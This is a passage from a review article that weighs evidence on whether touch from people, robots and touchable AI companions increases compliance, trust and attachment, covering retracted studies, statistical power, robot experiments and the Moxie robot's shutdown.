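The blood donation paper cites 19 earlier papers in which touch made people comply, tip, buy or persist. Guéguen wrote or co-wrote seven of them.

| Outcome | Papers from other authors | Guéguen's papers |
|---|---|---|
| Returning or giving coins | Kleinke (1977) | 1 |
| Answering questionnaires | Paulsell and Goldman (1984), Hornik (1987), Hornik and Ellis (1988), Nannberg and Hansen (1994) | 3, one of them retracted |
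| Tipping | Crusco and Wetzel (1984), Stephen and Zweigenhaft (1986), Hornik (1992), Lynn and colleagues (1998), Ebesu Hubbard and colleagues (2003) | 1 |
| Buying | Smith, Gier and Willis (1982), Hornik (1992) | 1 |
| Taking medicine | None | 1 |

The effect therefore still has support without the retracted papers. Twelve papers remain, and the studies of the 360 bystanders and the health programme, which also come from other researchers, bring the total to 14. The retractions don't affect Segrin's meta-analysis either, since it appeared years before Guéguen's papers on touch. A later meta-analysis, *Contact tactile et acceptation d'une requête* (Guéguen and Joule, 2008), concluded that the effect is real but varies with the outcome, but it is open to doubt because Guéguen and Joule also wrote the retracted cigarette paper.

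The evidence on demanding requests is weakened most. Brown told Retraction Watch that implausible methods affect dozens of Guéguen's papers, "perhaps even a hundred or more". The dog and antibiotics studies are therefore weak evidence, and an unexciting result doesn't exempt the blood drive study from the same doubt. Its statistical tests give the number of students as 291, ten more than took part. In one respect, though, it is easier to believe than most of his work, because the two men and four women who made the requests were probably the six co-authors named on the paper.

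More generally, the published studies seem to report too many successes. Guéguen and colleagues say that studies in this area usually have 30 to 40 people per group. With 35 per group, a study has only about a 40 per cent chance of detecting a rise in agreement from 40 to 60 per cent. Even if touch always had that effect, there should be about three failures for every two successes. Yet the blood donation paper cites no earlier failures, even though it appeared in a journal that exists to publish null results. Some failures probably went unpublished, so the true average effect is likely to be lower than 0.21.

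### What else changes when someone touches a stranger

Because a waitress knows which customers she has touched, she may also stand closer to them, smile longer or speak more warmly, and any of these could earn her a bigger tip. Researchers call this problem confederate bias, after the confederates, or assistants, who play a part in an experiment. If the assistants also choose whom to touch, they may avoid unfriendly-looking people who would have refused anyway.

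Research assistants can bias a touch experiment without being dishonest. *Should I Touch the Customer?* examined people who were told to touch someone. They expected the other person to feel worse, worried about how they themselves would come across, and found the encounter more awkward. A research assistant in that state might compensate by being extra friendly, which would exaggerate the effect of touch, or might stiffen up, which would hide it. Drug trials avoid such problems by keeping the doctor from knowing who gets the real pill, but touch experiments can't do the same because the assistant knows who is being touched.

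A machine can deliver the touch instead. Antal Haans and Wijnand IJsselsteijn, at Eindhoven University of Technology, gave people an arm strap that vibrated to represent a touch from someone they were communicating with by text. In *The virtual Midas touch* (2008), they reported that people who received the vibration helped more often, but the difference wasn't significant. They concluded that this result undermined the rationale for sending touches electronically. A second paper with the same title, *The virtual midas touch* (2009), described what appears to be the same experiment but reached nearly the opposite conclusion, because the difference, though still not significant, was about as large as the effect of a real touch in published studies.

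The same data can fit both readings. If 15 of 25 people help after a vibration and 10 of 25 help without one, φ is 0.20, almost exactly Segrin's average. But the 95 per cent confidence interval for the difference runs from 7 percentage points less helping after a vibration to 47 points more, so the result is also compatible with no effect. Matching Segrin's average isn't much reassurance if that average is too high.

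Haans and colleagues returned to the problem in *A virtual Midas touch?* (2014) with two experiments and a meta-analysis. The confederate knew which participants had received the vibration in one experiment but not in the other. They concluded that a vibrating device can make people as helpful as a real touch does, and they recommended such devices to avoid confederate bias. Their design is the best in the field-study tradition, but their conclusion draws on both experiments and the meta-analysis. Only the experiment with the uninformed confederate is protected from the bias, so combining its results with those of the other experiment or older field studies reintroduces the bias.

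Spapé and colleagues removed the confederate from the room. They placed 48 pairs of people in separate rooms to play the ultimatum game, in which one player proposes how to split a sum, here 30 cents, and the other accepts the split or leaves both with nothing. Each offer came with a vibration on both palms, a tone, or silence. The computer had made up all the offers and signals that players received. People accepted more offers after a vibration, and it also made their own later offers more generous.

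A smile or tone of voice cannot explain that result. But accepting an offer in this game always earns the player money, so "compliance" means taking a few cents instead of punishing a stingy partner. The researchers excluded 14 participants, some because they had noticed the deception and others because they accepted nearly every offer. Spapé himself suggested in Aalto University's *It matters who touches you when you make decisions* that the Midas touch may be less impressive than its legend.

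### Touch under laboratory control

If C-tactile fibres produce the effect, slow stroking should make people more generous than other kinds of touch. *Slow touch targeting CT-fibres does not increase prosocial behaviour* (Rosenberger, Ree and colleagues, 2018) tested this in three experiments. In the first two, an experimenter either stroked participants' skin with a soft brush at 3 centimetres per second or tapped it. The participants then played a trust game in which another player sent them money, the researchers multiplied it by three or six, and the participants decided how much to send back.

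People found the stroking more pleasant, but they returned no more money after it. The combined data were about ten times as probable if the type of touch made no difference as under the rival hypothesis. Both groups were touched, so these two experiments couldn't show whether touch is better than none. The third experiment tested this by having people divide money between themselves and a stranger after slow stroking, even slower stroking, or watching a moving image with no touch. Touch had no advantage here either, with a Bayes factor of nearly 10 in favour of no difference.

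These results are evidence against the last step of the nerve-fibre route, from stroking to trust. A designer who tunes a robot's arm to the ideal stroking speed has no evidence that the speed alone will make the owner more generous. The results are less relevant to the restaurant, because being stroked with a brush in a laboratory doesn't suggest to people that someone likes them. Rosenberger and colleagues think this lack of social meaning explains their result.

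Twenty participants in the trust games guessed the hypothesis. When the researchers multiplied the money by six, those in this group who found the touch more pleasant returned more. They may have been doing what they thought the experimenters wanted, which is a concern for any study of this kind.

Other laboratory studies have found effects of human touch. *The prosocial effect of touching midas* (Bownds, 2022) describes a brain-scanning experiment that used the dictator game, in which a player decides how much money to share. People gave more after the experimenter touched their hand. In *Friendly touch increases gratitude by inducing communal feelings*, people felt more grateful to a confederate who had touched them, and liked the confederate more. The p-values for three of its outcomes were .041, .030 and .018, so these results may be fragile, like the original coffee and heat-pack results.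 The problem of bias also returns when an experimenter or confederate does the touching.

Bregulla, Packheiser and colleagues, in *Affective touch and face recognition* (2026), controlled the touch more tightly. They preregistered their analysis and showed 96 unfamiliar, neutral faces to 57 people. While a face was on the screen, a hidden assistant in a satin glove stroked the participant's forearm, rested a hand on it, or did nothing. Participants had to imagine the touch came from the person on the screen. Two days later, they took a surprise memory test.

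Touch did not help participants remember the faces. The data were about eight times as probable if touch had no effect as if it had a medium one. Touch also did not change how attractive they found the faces, with a Bayes factor of about 6 for no effect. For trustworthiness, the outcome that matters most here, the Bayes factor was 0.94, which leaves open whether touch makes a stranger look trustworthy. Trustworthiness was also an exploratory outcome, and the study doesn't test compliance because nobody asked the participants to do anything.

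An average can also hide opposite reactions. When guides on a university tour touched visitors on the arm, visitors who disliked being touched rated the guide and the campus lower, according to the Wisconsin School of Business. But in Bregulla's experiment, people's attitudes to touch did not affect how they judged the faces.

### The missing replication

There is no known preregistered replication of the effect of touch on compliance. That is surprising for an effect so famous and inexpensive to test, especially since the coffee and heat-pack experiments both received large replications within 11 years. Reviewers still cite the original studies. *Touch as emotion regulation*, published in January 2026, lists the phone booth and restaurant studies among its evidence that touch promotes cooperation.

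For now, a small effect on requests that are easy to grant seems more likely than no effect, because several independent teams reported one over three decades and the vibration experiments also suggest one. Such an effect only weakly supports the amplification view, which is right only if touch works when people have a reason to say no.

A good replication would divide the waitress's job between two assistants. One would touch people or not, as assigned by a computer, and the other would make the request without having seen who was touched. Detecting a rise in agreement from 40 to 60 per cent would take about 100 people per group. Some of the requests should be demanding, because the dog study and the blood-drive study had conflicting results, and Guéguen worked on both.

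## Whether a robot's touch or hug changes what people do

Unlike a waitress, a robot can keep its words, voice and gestures the same whether or not it touches someone. This gives robot experiments an advantage over most research on human touch, though few of them are large enough to make full use of it.

### A pat on the hand

Hoffmann and Krämer carried out the most direct test of compliance. Their 48 participants were students who had volunteered to try out a robot counsellor, a hard plastic Nao less than 60 centimetres tall. Each student rested their left hand on a box that supposedly measured how stressful the conversation was. The box was actually a covered shoebox full of books, used to keep the hand within the robot's reach. For half of the students, the robot leaned forward at four points in the conversation and patted the back of the hand three times. For the other half, it made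 the same movement at a higher angle and patted the air. An assistant ran the robot from another room, so the experimenter with the students didn't know which of them it had touched.

During the third pat, the robot mentioned a popular Business English course that would look good on a CV, and asked whether the student was interested. Six students gave unclear answers such as "maybe". Of the rest, 17 of the 21 it touched said yes, compared with 10 of the 21 it did not touch (χ² = 5.08, p = .02, φ = .35).

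The article reports these results as 63 and 37 per cent, which makes the compliance rates look lower than they were. Those figures are each group's share of the 27 students who said yes. The compliance rates are 17/21, or 81 per cent, and 10/21, or 48 per cent. The gap between them and its standard error (SE) are:

$$0.81 - 0.48 = 0.33 \qquad \text{SE} = \sqrt{\frac{0.81 \times 0.19}{21} + \frac{0.48 \times 0.52}{21}} \approx 0.14$$

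The 95 per cent interval for the gap runs from roughly 6 to 61 percentage points, or 1.96 standard errors either side. The pat would persuade about one student in 17 at the lower end and three in five at the upper end.

Counting the three unclear answers in each group as refusals gives 17 of 24 against 10 of 24, a gap of 29 points that is still just significant (p = .04). But the result is fragile. If one more of the touched students had said no, the original comparison would have missed significance. Fisher's exact test, which is better suited to small samples, already puts that comparison just short of significance (p = .052). Hoffmann and Krämer also left out a 49th participant, a woman in the touch group who strongly disliked touch and rated the robot poorly. Her aversion is a reason to treat her as unusual, but some robot owners will share it.

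Ten of the untouched students said yes and 17 of the touched students did, which was the smallest number that could have produced a significant result. A study this small can detect only a very large effect, so the true effect is probably smaller than the 33 points observed. The φ of .35 is well above Segrin's average of .21 for human touch, which is itself probably too high.

The robot asked the students only whether they were interested in a course, so saying yes was easy and committed them to nothing. Hoffmann and Krämer acknowledge this and suggest that a future study could ask people to sign a registration form.

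### Compliance without a change of opinion

The pats had little effect on anything else. After the conversation, the experimenter came in and dropped a pile of papers. Thirteen of 23 touched students helped pick them up, compared with 9 of 23 untouched students, a difference that could easily be due to chance (p = .24). The confidence interval runs from 11 percentage points less helping to 46 points more, so touch may still affect helping. Also, the experimenter, who needed the help, had not touched the students.

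Students rated their closeness to the robot at 1.92 out of 7 with touch and 2.00 without it. Both groups found it about equally warm, humanlike and sympathetic (2.90 and 2.94 out of 5), and were about equally satisfied with the conversation. The touched students smiled or laughed more, at 55 of 96 possible moments compared with 26, and reported a better mood. However, neither of the two significant results for mood would be significant on a two-tailed test. Both came from one-tailed tests, which are used to detect a difference only in the predicted direction and so halve the p-value.

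Hoffmann and Krämer suggest that the touch worked on a subconscious, emotional level, while the questionnaires captured a more considered judgement. If so, owners would find the influence hard to notice, and asking them whether they like the robot would not reveal it. But this explanation fits poorly with the amplification view, which holds that people comply because they trust and feel affection for the robot, since these students said yes more often without liking the robot more.

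Other explanations are more ordinary. Someone who is laughing may agree to a harmless suggestion out of good humour, and the novelty of a pat from a three-fingered robot would presumably wear off. The students' opinions may also have shifted by too little for the study to detect. For their ratings of the robot, the 95 per cent interval for d runs from about −0.6 to 0.5. Chance may also account for much of the difference in compliance, in which case there is less of a mismatch to explain.

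The students interpreted the pats differently. Some thought the robot was trying to calm them or form a bond, while others thought it was emphasizing its words. One woman at first thought the robot was broken. If the effect depends on people seeing touch as a sign of care, it should be strongest in the first group, but the study was too small to test that.

Hoffmann and Krämer also describe an experiment in which a robot touched people's arms while making them unfair offers in the ultimatum game. Brain recordings suggested that the offers seemed less unfair to people when the robot touched them, but their decisions stayed the same.

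### A robot that urges people to take risks

Ren and Belpaeme (2024), in *Tactile interaction with social robots influences attitudes and behaviour*, had a Nao robot encourage people to take risks in a computer game. Their 38 participants played with 30 balloons. Each click inflates a balloon a little and earns one cent. The player can bank the money at any time and move on, but loses that balloon's earnings if it bursts, and can't tell when that will happen. On the 60th click, for example, a player risks 59 cents to gain one more. The number of clicks therefore measures willingness to take risks. The usual score is the average number of clicks on balloons that did not burst, because a burst hides how many times the player meant to click.

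Everyone played four rounds in varying order, one alone and three with the robot, which urged them to keep pumping when they wanted to stop early. In one of the robot rounds, it also invited them to shake its hand, give it a high five or touch its head. In another they held it on their lap, and in the third there was no contact.

The average score was 62 with light touch, 61 with the robot on the lap, 56 with the robot but no touch, and 55 alone. Scores were significantly higher with either kind of touch than with the robot but no touch, and the difference for light touch corresponds to a d of about 0.5. Encouragement without touch made almost no difference compared with being alone, although earlier research had found that a robot's words alone could make people take more risks.

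This is better evidence for the amplification view than the pat on the hand, since the robot was pushing people towards risk. But the money was imaginary, and everyone received the same €5 voucher. The extra risk also didn't significantly reduce their imaginary earnings, which were €9.31 with light touch and €9.53 with no touch. A robot trying to persuade its owner to gamble with savings would meet much more resistance.

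The rounds also differed in ways other than touch. The light-touch round took about 15 minutes, compared with 8 for the round with a robot but no touch. In the light-touch round, the robot asked for each handshake or high five, and repeatedly granting these small favours may have made people readier to grant its next request, which was to keep pumping.

To test whether any physical contact would have the same effect, Ren and Belpaeme asked another 36 people to play while tapping a plastic box with the same texture as a Nao. On-screen messages signaled when to tap it. Scores were 60 with encouraging messages and taps, 59 with neutral messages and taps, and 57 without taps, and the differences were not significant. Ren and Belpaeme conclude that touching a robot is a social event, not just a physical one. That is plausible, but they didn't test whether the 3-point gain with the box differed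 from the 6-point gain with the robot, and the box also couldn't speak or gesture.

As with the pat on the hand, people's behaviour changed more clearly than their trust. Participants filled in a trust questionnaire before and after their first round with the robot. Those who began with light touch came to see it as more benevolent but less reliable and competent. After that round, however, trust did not differ significantly between people who had touched the robot lightly, held it or not touched it. Each group had only about a dozen people, so the comparison could have missed a considerable difference, but it doesn't support Ren and Belpaeme's statement that touch influences trust.

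Judging by participants' heartbeats, light touch was also associated with less stress, but holding the robot was not. Most people said having it on their lap felt like holding a baby, which may have made them feel responsible for it.

### Robots that hug back

A team at ATR, a research institute in Kyoto, has studied hugs with a robot that resembles a huge teddy bear and can put its arms around someone who hugs it. *A Robot that Encourages Self-Disclosure by Hug* (Shiomi, Nakata and colleagues, 2017) describes the robot. The experiments compare people whose hug the robot returns with people whose hug it doesn't, so they test the robot's response rather than hugging itself.

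Shiomi, Kanbara and colleagues, in *Robot Reciprocation of Hugs Increases Both Interacting Times and Self-disclosures*, tested the effect of a robot returning a hug with 48 people. People the robot hugged back spent longer with it and told it more about themselves. This result matters more for AI companions than interest in an English course does, because it concerns personal information. But a longer conversation leaves more time for disclosure, and people may find it awkward to leave while a very large robot bear is hugging them. Talking more about oneself also doesn't necessarily mean revealing anything sensitive.

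*A Hug from a Robot Encourages Prosocial Behavior* (2017) reports that people also gave more money to charity when the bear hugged them back. Donations are a stronger test than stated interest because they cost the giver something. The same team produced both findings with the same kind of robot, so a replication by another team would be valuable.

Children may respond similarly. *Socially assistive robots in child healthcare*, published in 2025, found that children who took an active part in exercises with a robot trusted it more, and that hugging produced the highest trust ratings. The robot also seemed to breathe, which may have made it feel more alive. The study measured trust and emotional relief, and suggests that such a robot could help children through medical procedures. This supports the benefit view, though a child who trusts a robot at the hospital may also trust one sold by a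 toy company.

### Comfort without generosity

Willemse and van Erp (2018), in *Social Touch in Human–Robot Interaction*, got a less encouraging result when they asked for money. They had 67 people watch two short scary films beside a Nao robot on the arm of the couch. The robot spoke soothing words eight times during the films. For about half the participants, it also laid a hand on their shoulder for 10 to 40 seconds.

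Afterwards, participants could donate part of their €30 payment to robot research. A third of the touched participants gave something, compared with 37.5 per cent of the others. The average gift was €3.98 in the touched group and €4.62 in the other group. When asked to stay for more questionnaires, both groups offered nearly the same amount of time, about 25 minutes.

This result seems to contradict Hoffmann and Krämer's, but both studies are too small to establish that. The 95 per cent interval for the difference in the share of donors runs from about 27 percentage points fewer with touch to 19 more. An increase of 6 to 19 points would fit both studies. Another explanation, from Willemse and van Erp, is that touch may work for trivial requests but not when people are asked for their own money. The donations to the hugging bear are evidence against that, unless a hug has a stronger effect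 than a mechanical hand on the shoulder.

The touch did seem to comfort people. During the robot's interventions, heart rates fell by 0.7 beats a minute from their starting level in the touched group and rose by 1.1 in the other. Touched participants also felt more intimacy with the robot, but none of the other five ratings of the relationship differed significantly, and neither did the two ratings of trust. This slight comfort, with no change in generosity, is roughly what the benefit view predicts.

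Willemse and van Erp also tested whether a robot's touch has more effect on people who already know the robot. Half of the participants began by chatting with it, playing a memory game, doing a quiz as a team and listening to a personal story. The others did the same things with the experimenter while the robot sat on the table. The first group reported more attachment to the robot, but its touch did not comfort them or add to their sense of intimacy any more than it did for the others. One session can create only a rudimentary bond, so this result is weak evidence about owners who have lived with a robot for a year.

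In an earlier experiment with the same kind of robot and film, Willemse and two colleagues found no effect of touch on physiology, opinions of the robot or donations. Willemse and van Erp think the later participants may have responded because they had all spent time near the robot before it touched them. Alternatively, the true effects may be small enough that some experiments detect them and others don't.

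### Watching a robot touch someone else

Large samples are easier to recruit when participants don't have to meet the robot. In *A Touching Connection*, Law, Malle and Scheutz showed people online a video of about 20 seconds. Someone is typing when the computer screen goes dark, and a PR2 robot explains which key to press. In half of the videos, the robot also puts a hand on the person's shoulder for 1.5 seconds. Viewers then rated how capable, reliable, sincere and ethical the robot seemed.

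In the first experiment, 538 viewers trusted the robot slightly more when it touched the person (4.63 versus 4.30 on a 0-to-7 scale, d = 0.23). They found it more comforting but more surprising. The second experiment, with 51 viewers, began with a photograph of the robot and the person shaking hands. The averages differed in the same direction, but the difference in trust was not significant.

The third experiment, with 335 viewers, did not repeat the benefit. Touch made no significant difference to viewers who received the original introduction. Others read that designers had built the robot either to please customers or to speed up data entry, and they trusted it less if it touched the person (4.06 compared with 4.59, d = −0.31). The handshake photograph removed this loss of trust. Trust seems to depend on whether viewers find the gesture more comforting or more inappropriate.

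Law and colleagues attribute the failure to replicate to sampling error and keep the hypothesis that touch increases trust. That is generous, because the third experiment's estimates of d for the original introduction (−0.04 without the handshake and −0.12 with it) fall outside the first experiment's 95 per cent interval of about 0.06 to 0.40. But each of those estimates came from only about 55 viewers, so a small benefit remains possible. Although Law and colleagues keep their hypothesis, they recommend that designers avoid such gestures for now.

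These viewers were judging a stranger's encounter with a work robot. People buy touchable companions partly to touch them, so contact is less likely to seem out of place to an owner. Law and colleagues point out that people who watch a touch may react differently from those who feel it.

### Who responds to a robot's touch

Valori, Fan and colleagues (2024), in *Propensity to trust shapes perceptions of comforting touch*, examined whether trust affects how people react to touch. They showed 152 people comics in which one character touches another who is sad. Some comics showed two humans and others a human and a robot. People who were generally more inclined to trust technology judged the robot more trustworthy and its touch more appropriate and pleasant. A general inclination to trust other people was not linked to the same higher ratings for the robot.

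These are judgements of drawings, and the link is a correlation, but Ren and Belpaeme found a similar pattern in their balloon game. People with more negative attitudes to robots took fewer risks, and the correlation was −0.19 when they played alone, −0.34 with the robot but no touch, and −0.64 with light touch. Touch may have made the robot more influential mainly with people who already felt comfortable with robots. With 38 participants, however, the differences between these correlations are uncertain.

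If readiness to trust does matter, laboratory averages could understate the effect on people who buy AI companions, since someone wary of robots is unlikely to buy one. How well the robot performs matters too. Valori and colleagues cite an experiment in which older adults trusted a robot more when it touched them while helping with a task, but only if it made no mistakes.

### Touching and being touched

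The amplification view predicts that touch has the strongest effect when the robot initiates it, but with most of today's products, the owner touches the robot.

Shiomi (2016) compared being touched by a robot with touching one. A small robot asked people to do a monotonous computer task. It stroked some people's hands, others touched its hand, and a third group had no contact. Both kinds of touch made people put in more effort. In describing this experiment, Hoffmann and Krämer emphasise that the people whose hands the robot stroked kept going significantly longer. But these people had to touch the robot's hand first, so the experiment didn't test touch initiated purely by the robot. Hoffmann and Krämer designed their own experiment partly to avoid this problem.

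Other evidence suggests that touching a robot can matter as much as being touched by one. Law and colleagues mention a study in which people preferred touching a robot to having it touch them, and another in which people who touched an android's arm made more trusting choices in a bargaining game. In *Touching a Mechanical Body* (Li, Ju and Reeves, 2017), a Nao robot asked 31 students to touch or point to parts of its body during an anatomy lesson. Their skin conductance, a sign of arousal, rose more when they touched places such as its buttocks than places such as its hands. It didn't differ in this way when they only pointed. People therefore apply some of the social rules about bodies to robots, but brief embarrassment doesn't make them more likely to do what a robot asks.

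People may need a spoken invitation before they touch a robot. *Speech-touch integration for affective human–robot interaction*, a 2026 review, describes an experiment in which people did not respond when the robot Pepper held out its hand or opened its arms. They were much more likely to respond when it also said something like "Let me give you a hug." Touch did not affect how likeable or intelligent they thought the robot was. This gives some support to sceptics of embodiment, since whether people touched the robot depended on what it said.

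In *Mapping Embodied Affective Touch Strategies on a Humanoid Robot* (2026), most people were comfortable touching a humanoid robot, but those who continued to think of it as a stranger were much less comfortable. After one session, nine of the 30 people saw the robot in a different social role, including two who had first called it a colleague or student and now called it a relative. This before-and-after comparison can't separate the effect of touch from that of time spent with the robot.

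*Effects of Robotic Touch on Older Users During Walking Guidance* (2026) reports less favourable results for touch. A humanoid robot guided 24 older adults on a walk under four contact conditions. Skin conductance suggested that they were slightly less stressed without contact, while contact had no significant effect on their heart rates. The researchers also treated walking close to the robot as a sign of trust, but this measure is doubtful because the type of contact itself limits how far apart the person and robot can be.

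None of these newer studies asked people to comply with a request, and there is no known direct replication of Hoffmann and Krämer's experiment. If touch really raised agreement from 48 to 60 per cent, a replication would need about 270 people per group to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting the increase.

| Study | Sample | Type of touch | Outcome | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hoffmann and Krämer | 48 students | Robot pats the hand | Interest in a course | 81% with touch, 48% without |
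| Hoffmann and Krämer | Same students | Same | Helping, closeness, opinion of the robot | No significant difference |
| Ren and Belpaeme | 38 people | Person touches or holds the robot | Risk score in a balloon game | 62 and 61 with touch, 56 without |
| Ren and Belpaeme | 36 people | Person taps a plastic box | Same | No significant difference |
| Shiomi | – | Robot strokes the hand, or person touches its hand | Effort on a dull task | Higher with both |
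| Shiomi and colleagues | 48 people | Robot returns a hug | Time spent, self-disclosure | Both higher |
| *A Hug from a Robot Encourages Prosocial Behavior* | – | Robot returns a hug | Donations | Higher |
| Willemse and van Erp | 67 people | Robot's hand on the shoulder | Donations, extra time | No significant difference |
| Willemse and van Erp | Same people | Same | Heart rate, intimacy | Lower heart rate, more intimacy |
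| *Effects of Robotic Touch on Older Users During Walking Guidance* | 24 older adults | Contact while walking | Stress | Marginally lower without contact |
| Law and colleagues | 538, 51 and 335 viewers | Robot touches someone else's shoulder | Trust | Higher, then no significant difference, then unchanged or lower |

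## Whether touchable companions deepen attachment, and for whom

An hour with a Nao robot reveals little about the effects of stroking the same robot every evening for a year. Daily contact might do the owner good, and it might create a lasting bond that makes the owner easier to influence. There is fair evidence that touch from a machine can do people good, less evidence that a body strengthens the bond, and very little that the bond makes people easier to influence.

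### Comfort from objects and robots

The best evidence for the benefit view comes from health research. Packheiser, Hartmann and colleagues (2024) combined 137 studies that compared touch with no touch. The adults, most of whom received massage, had a medium-sized benefit on average (g = 0.52). Touch from an object or robot also helped.

| Source of the touch | Physical health, g (95% interval) | Mental health, g (95% interval) |
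|---|---|---|
| Another person | 0.51 (0.38 to 0.64) | 0.58 (0.43 to 0.73) |
| An object or robot | 0.56 (0.24 to 0.88) | 0.34 (0.19 to 0.49) |

By these figures, objects and robots do as much as people for physical health but less for mental health. A g of 0.34 is still worth having, since someone who received the touch would be better off than someone who didn't about 60 per cent of the time. The mental health difference between human and object touch was only just significant (p = .022), and Packheiser and colleagues warn that they ran many tests. Only 14 of the 85 adult studies involved objects or robots, and the average combines the two, so it isn't an estimate for robots alone.

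The true benefits are probably smaller than the meta-analysis estimated. Small studies tended to report larger effects, which suggests that some small studies with null results went unpublished. Individual studies also had low statistical power. With the average adult sample of about 26 people per group, a study had a 45 per cent chance of detecting the overall effect and just over a 20 per cent chance of detecting an effect of 0.34. Participants always know whether something is touching them, so placebo effects may account for part of the benefit. The meta-analysis also left out long-term outcomes.

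The studies measured outcomes such as pain, anxiety, sleep and blood pressure, which are not evidence of influence. A person can feel better after being touched by a machine without coming to trust it. The benefit doesn't seem to depend on a bond either, since adults gained as much from the touch of a health professional (0.50) as from that of a partner, relative or friend (0.51). Packheiser and colleagues recommend building robots that form a close relationship with the person they touch, but their own comparison gives little support for this.

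Adults benefited more when they had more sessions, by about 0.02 per session, so owners have a good reason to use a comforting robot often. Frequent use would give the robot's maker more opportunities to influence them, so touch may indirectly increase persuasion whether or not each hug makes owners more compliant.

### What would count as attachment

Khan and Blagrove (2026) think robotics researchers use the word "attachment" too loosely. In *A Procedure for Classifying Attachments and Affective Social Bonds in Human-Robot Dyads*, they propose tests for it, such as whether a person prefers the robot to another of the same model and turns to it when frightened or ill. They start from the developmental psychologist Mary Ainsworth's account of an affectional bond, which lasts, matters emotionally and is with one particular individual whom no other can replace. The person wants to be near that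 individual and is distressed by unwanted separation. The bond is an attachment only if the person also finds security in it, as a refuge in distress and a base from which to explore.

Few studies of robots come near this standard. Khan and Blagrove cite a review of 30 studies of human-robot attachment, all of which used subjective measures such as questionnaires. Sixteen lasted less than a day, and only five lasted two months or longer.

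Bomb-disposal crews provide better evidence of a bond than most laboratory volunteers do. Some operators name their robots, grieve when an explosion destroys one, and would rather have their own robot repaired than get an identical replacement. These observations are uncontrolled, and the crews use the robots in real danger. But the robots are not soft and do not chat, so evidently people can bond with a particular machine without either quality.

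Khan and Blagrove point out that software can easily imitate a personal relationship by remembering a user's name and history, and that a company can copy the whole persona to another device. Contact with a parent's body steadies a newborn's temperature and heartbeat, and a warm robot might conceivably have a similar effect on its owner, which an app can't. Khan and Blagrove don't think today's robots are suitable for testing this.

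### Robot pets over weeks and months

Paro, the robot seal, has the strongest record of any robot pet. In one care home, residents became more sociable during their first month with two of the seals, and the stress hormone levels in their urine improved. Khan and Blagrove count this among the field's best physiological evidence, but the study had no control group, so the novelty of the robots could explain the changes.

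A later trial by Wendy Moyle and colleagues, published in 2017, had much better controls. Over ten weeks, 415 Australian care-home residents with dementia received sessions with a working Paro, sessions with a Paro whose robotic features were off, or their usual care. The working robot improved mood and reduced agitation more than usual care did, but it outperformed the inactive one only in engaging residents. Since both seals were soft and strokable, much of the benefit may have come from having something furry to hold.

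Hayley Robinson and colleagues measured loneliness in a smaller trial in New Zealand, published in 2013. Forty care-home residents either spent time with Paro twice a week for 12 weeks or kept to the home's normal activities, and loneliness fell in the Paro group compared with the other. This supports the benefit view, though normal activities are a weaker comparison than an inactive seal. Neither Moyle's trial nor the one-month study tested whether residents cared about a particular seal rather than any robot of that kind.

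Publicity for newer robot pets goes beyond the evidence. Kotas reports that Moflin is supposed to relieve loneliness, and Talker News' *Can a robot rabbit toy that uses AI help combat loneliness?* (2026) describes scientists' hopes that an AI rabbit will help older people cope with stress and loneliness. The University of Florida's *The benefits and drawbacks of human-robot companionship* describes a study in which 20 students lived with a small robot called Eilik for a week and kept a journal. They valued shared experience, support, mutual investment in the relationship and unpredictability, but a robot is still a novelty after only a week.

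### Attachment without a body

People also become attached to AI that they can't touch. In the *Longitudinal Study on Social and Emotional Use of AI Conversational Agent* (2025), active users of a chat-only AI reported a 61 per cent increase in attachment, while a comparison group showed no significant change. However, 21 of the 45 people whose scores rose denied that they had become emotionally attached, and the reasons they gave included the text-only interface. A voice or a body might therefore deepen attachment further.

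The strongest evidence comes from *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships* (Kirk, Davidson and colleagues, 2025). The researchers adjusted a language model's internal activations to make its behaviour more or less relationship-seeking, then randomly assigned 2,028 British adults to the different versions. Participants chatted with the model for five to ten minutes every weekday for four weeks.

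At first, people found the relationship-seeking versions 11 points more engaging than the colder ones on a 100-point scale, but the gap had shrunk to 4 points by the twentieth session. Yet people's sadness at the end of their conversations grew over the month, and it grew faster with the relationship-seeking versions. Those versions raised this sadness by 6 points on average and did not improve emotional or social health.

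This complicates the sceptical argument that people's responses to machines fade with novelty. Participants' enjoyment declined, but their sadness at parting, a sign of attachment, increased. Most of the increase came in the final week, so it may partly reflect the imminent loss of daily access. Sadness at parting is also only one part of attachment by Ainsworth's standard. Even so, talk alone had produced it within a month, which supports the sceptics' claim that conversation can create a bond without a body.

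There is less evidence on how much a body adds. Jiang, Wu and colleagues (2026) made one relevant comparison in *Deco*. Their phone app turned a cherished possession, such as a plush toy, into a talking character, while the toy itself remained an ordinary toy. Twenty-five people tried both this character and a personalised digital companion with no physical counterpart. They rated their emotional bond at 5.80 out of 7 with the toy's character and 3.36 with the digital companion, an effect size (d) of about 1.8.

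One participant readily accepted the toy's character but asked the digital companion, "Why do you care about me?" The amplification view predicts this loss of suspicion. But participants were already fond of their toys, so the study can't show that a newly bought physical companion creates affection. The toy's character also kept a diary about its imagined life, which participants said made it feel alive. The stronger bond didn't lead participants to reveal more. They talked about their own lives in 25 per cent of their messages to the digital companion but only 14 per cent of those to the toy's character. They preferred to ask the toy's character about its day.

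Seventeen of the participants then used Deco at home for a week. Their well-being improved slightly and their loneliness did not change significantly, but there was no control group.

### The closure of Moxie

Embodied, an American company, released Moxie in 2020 as a companion for children aged 5 to 10. The 15-inch robot had an animated face and cost $799. It talked using a language model on remote servers. In December 2024 Embodied ran out of money, and Axios' *Maker of AI robots for kids abruptly shutters* (2024) reported that all Moxies would probably stop working within days, with no refunds. Embodied's *OpenMoxie Release* later offered families software to run the robot at home, but no technical support.

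Videos of crying children spread on social media. Popular Science's *‘I love you… goodbye’* reports that one owner asked her Moxie robot whether she should keep it on her shelf after the shutdown. Moxie said that would be nice, because "that way I'll always be close by". When she told it that she loved it, it said it loved her too.

The videos are good evidence that some children were distressed, but they can't show how many. Yang, Ma and colleagues (2025), in *I don't Want You to Die*, searched three platforms and found 11 different videos about the shutdown, though tens of thousands of families had owned a Moxie. People are also more likely to post a video of a sobbing child than of one who wasn't upset. The researchers showed four of the clips to 72 adults and asked who was to blame, but did not study the children themselves.

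In heise online's *Networked children's robot Moxie AI dies because company is bankrupt*, Marion Kern warns that losing the robot could be especially hard on autistic children, who may withdraw further, and that a different robot would not help them. This is an expert's opinion, but whether another robot could replace Moxie is the right question, because being irreplaceable is part of Ainsworth's definition of a bond.

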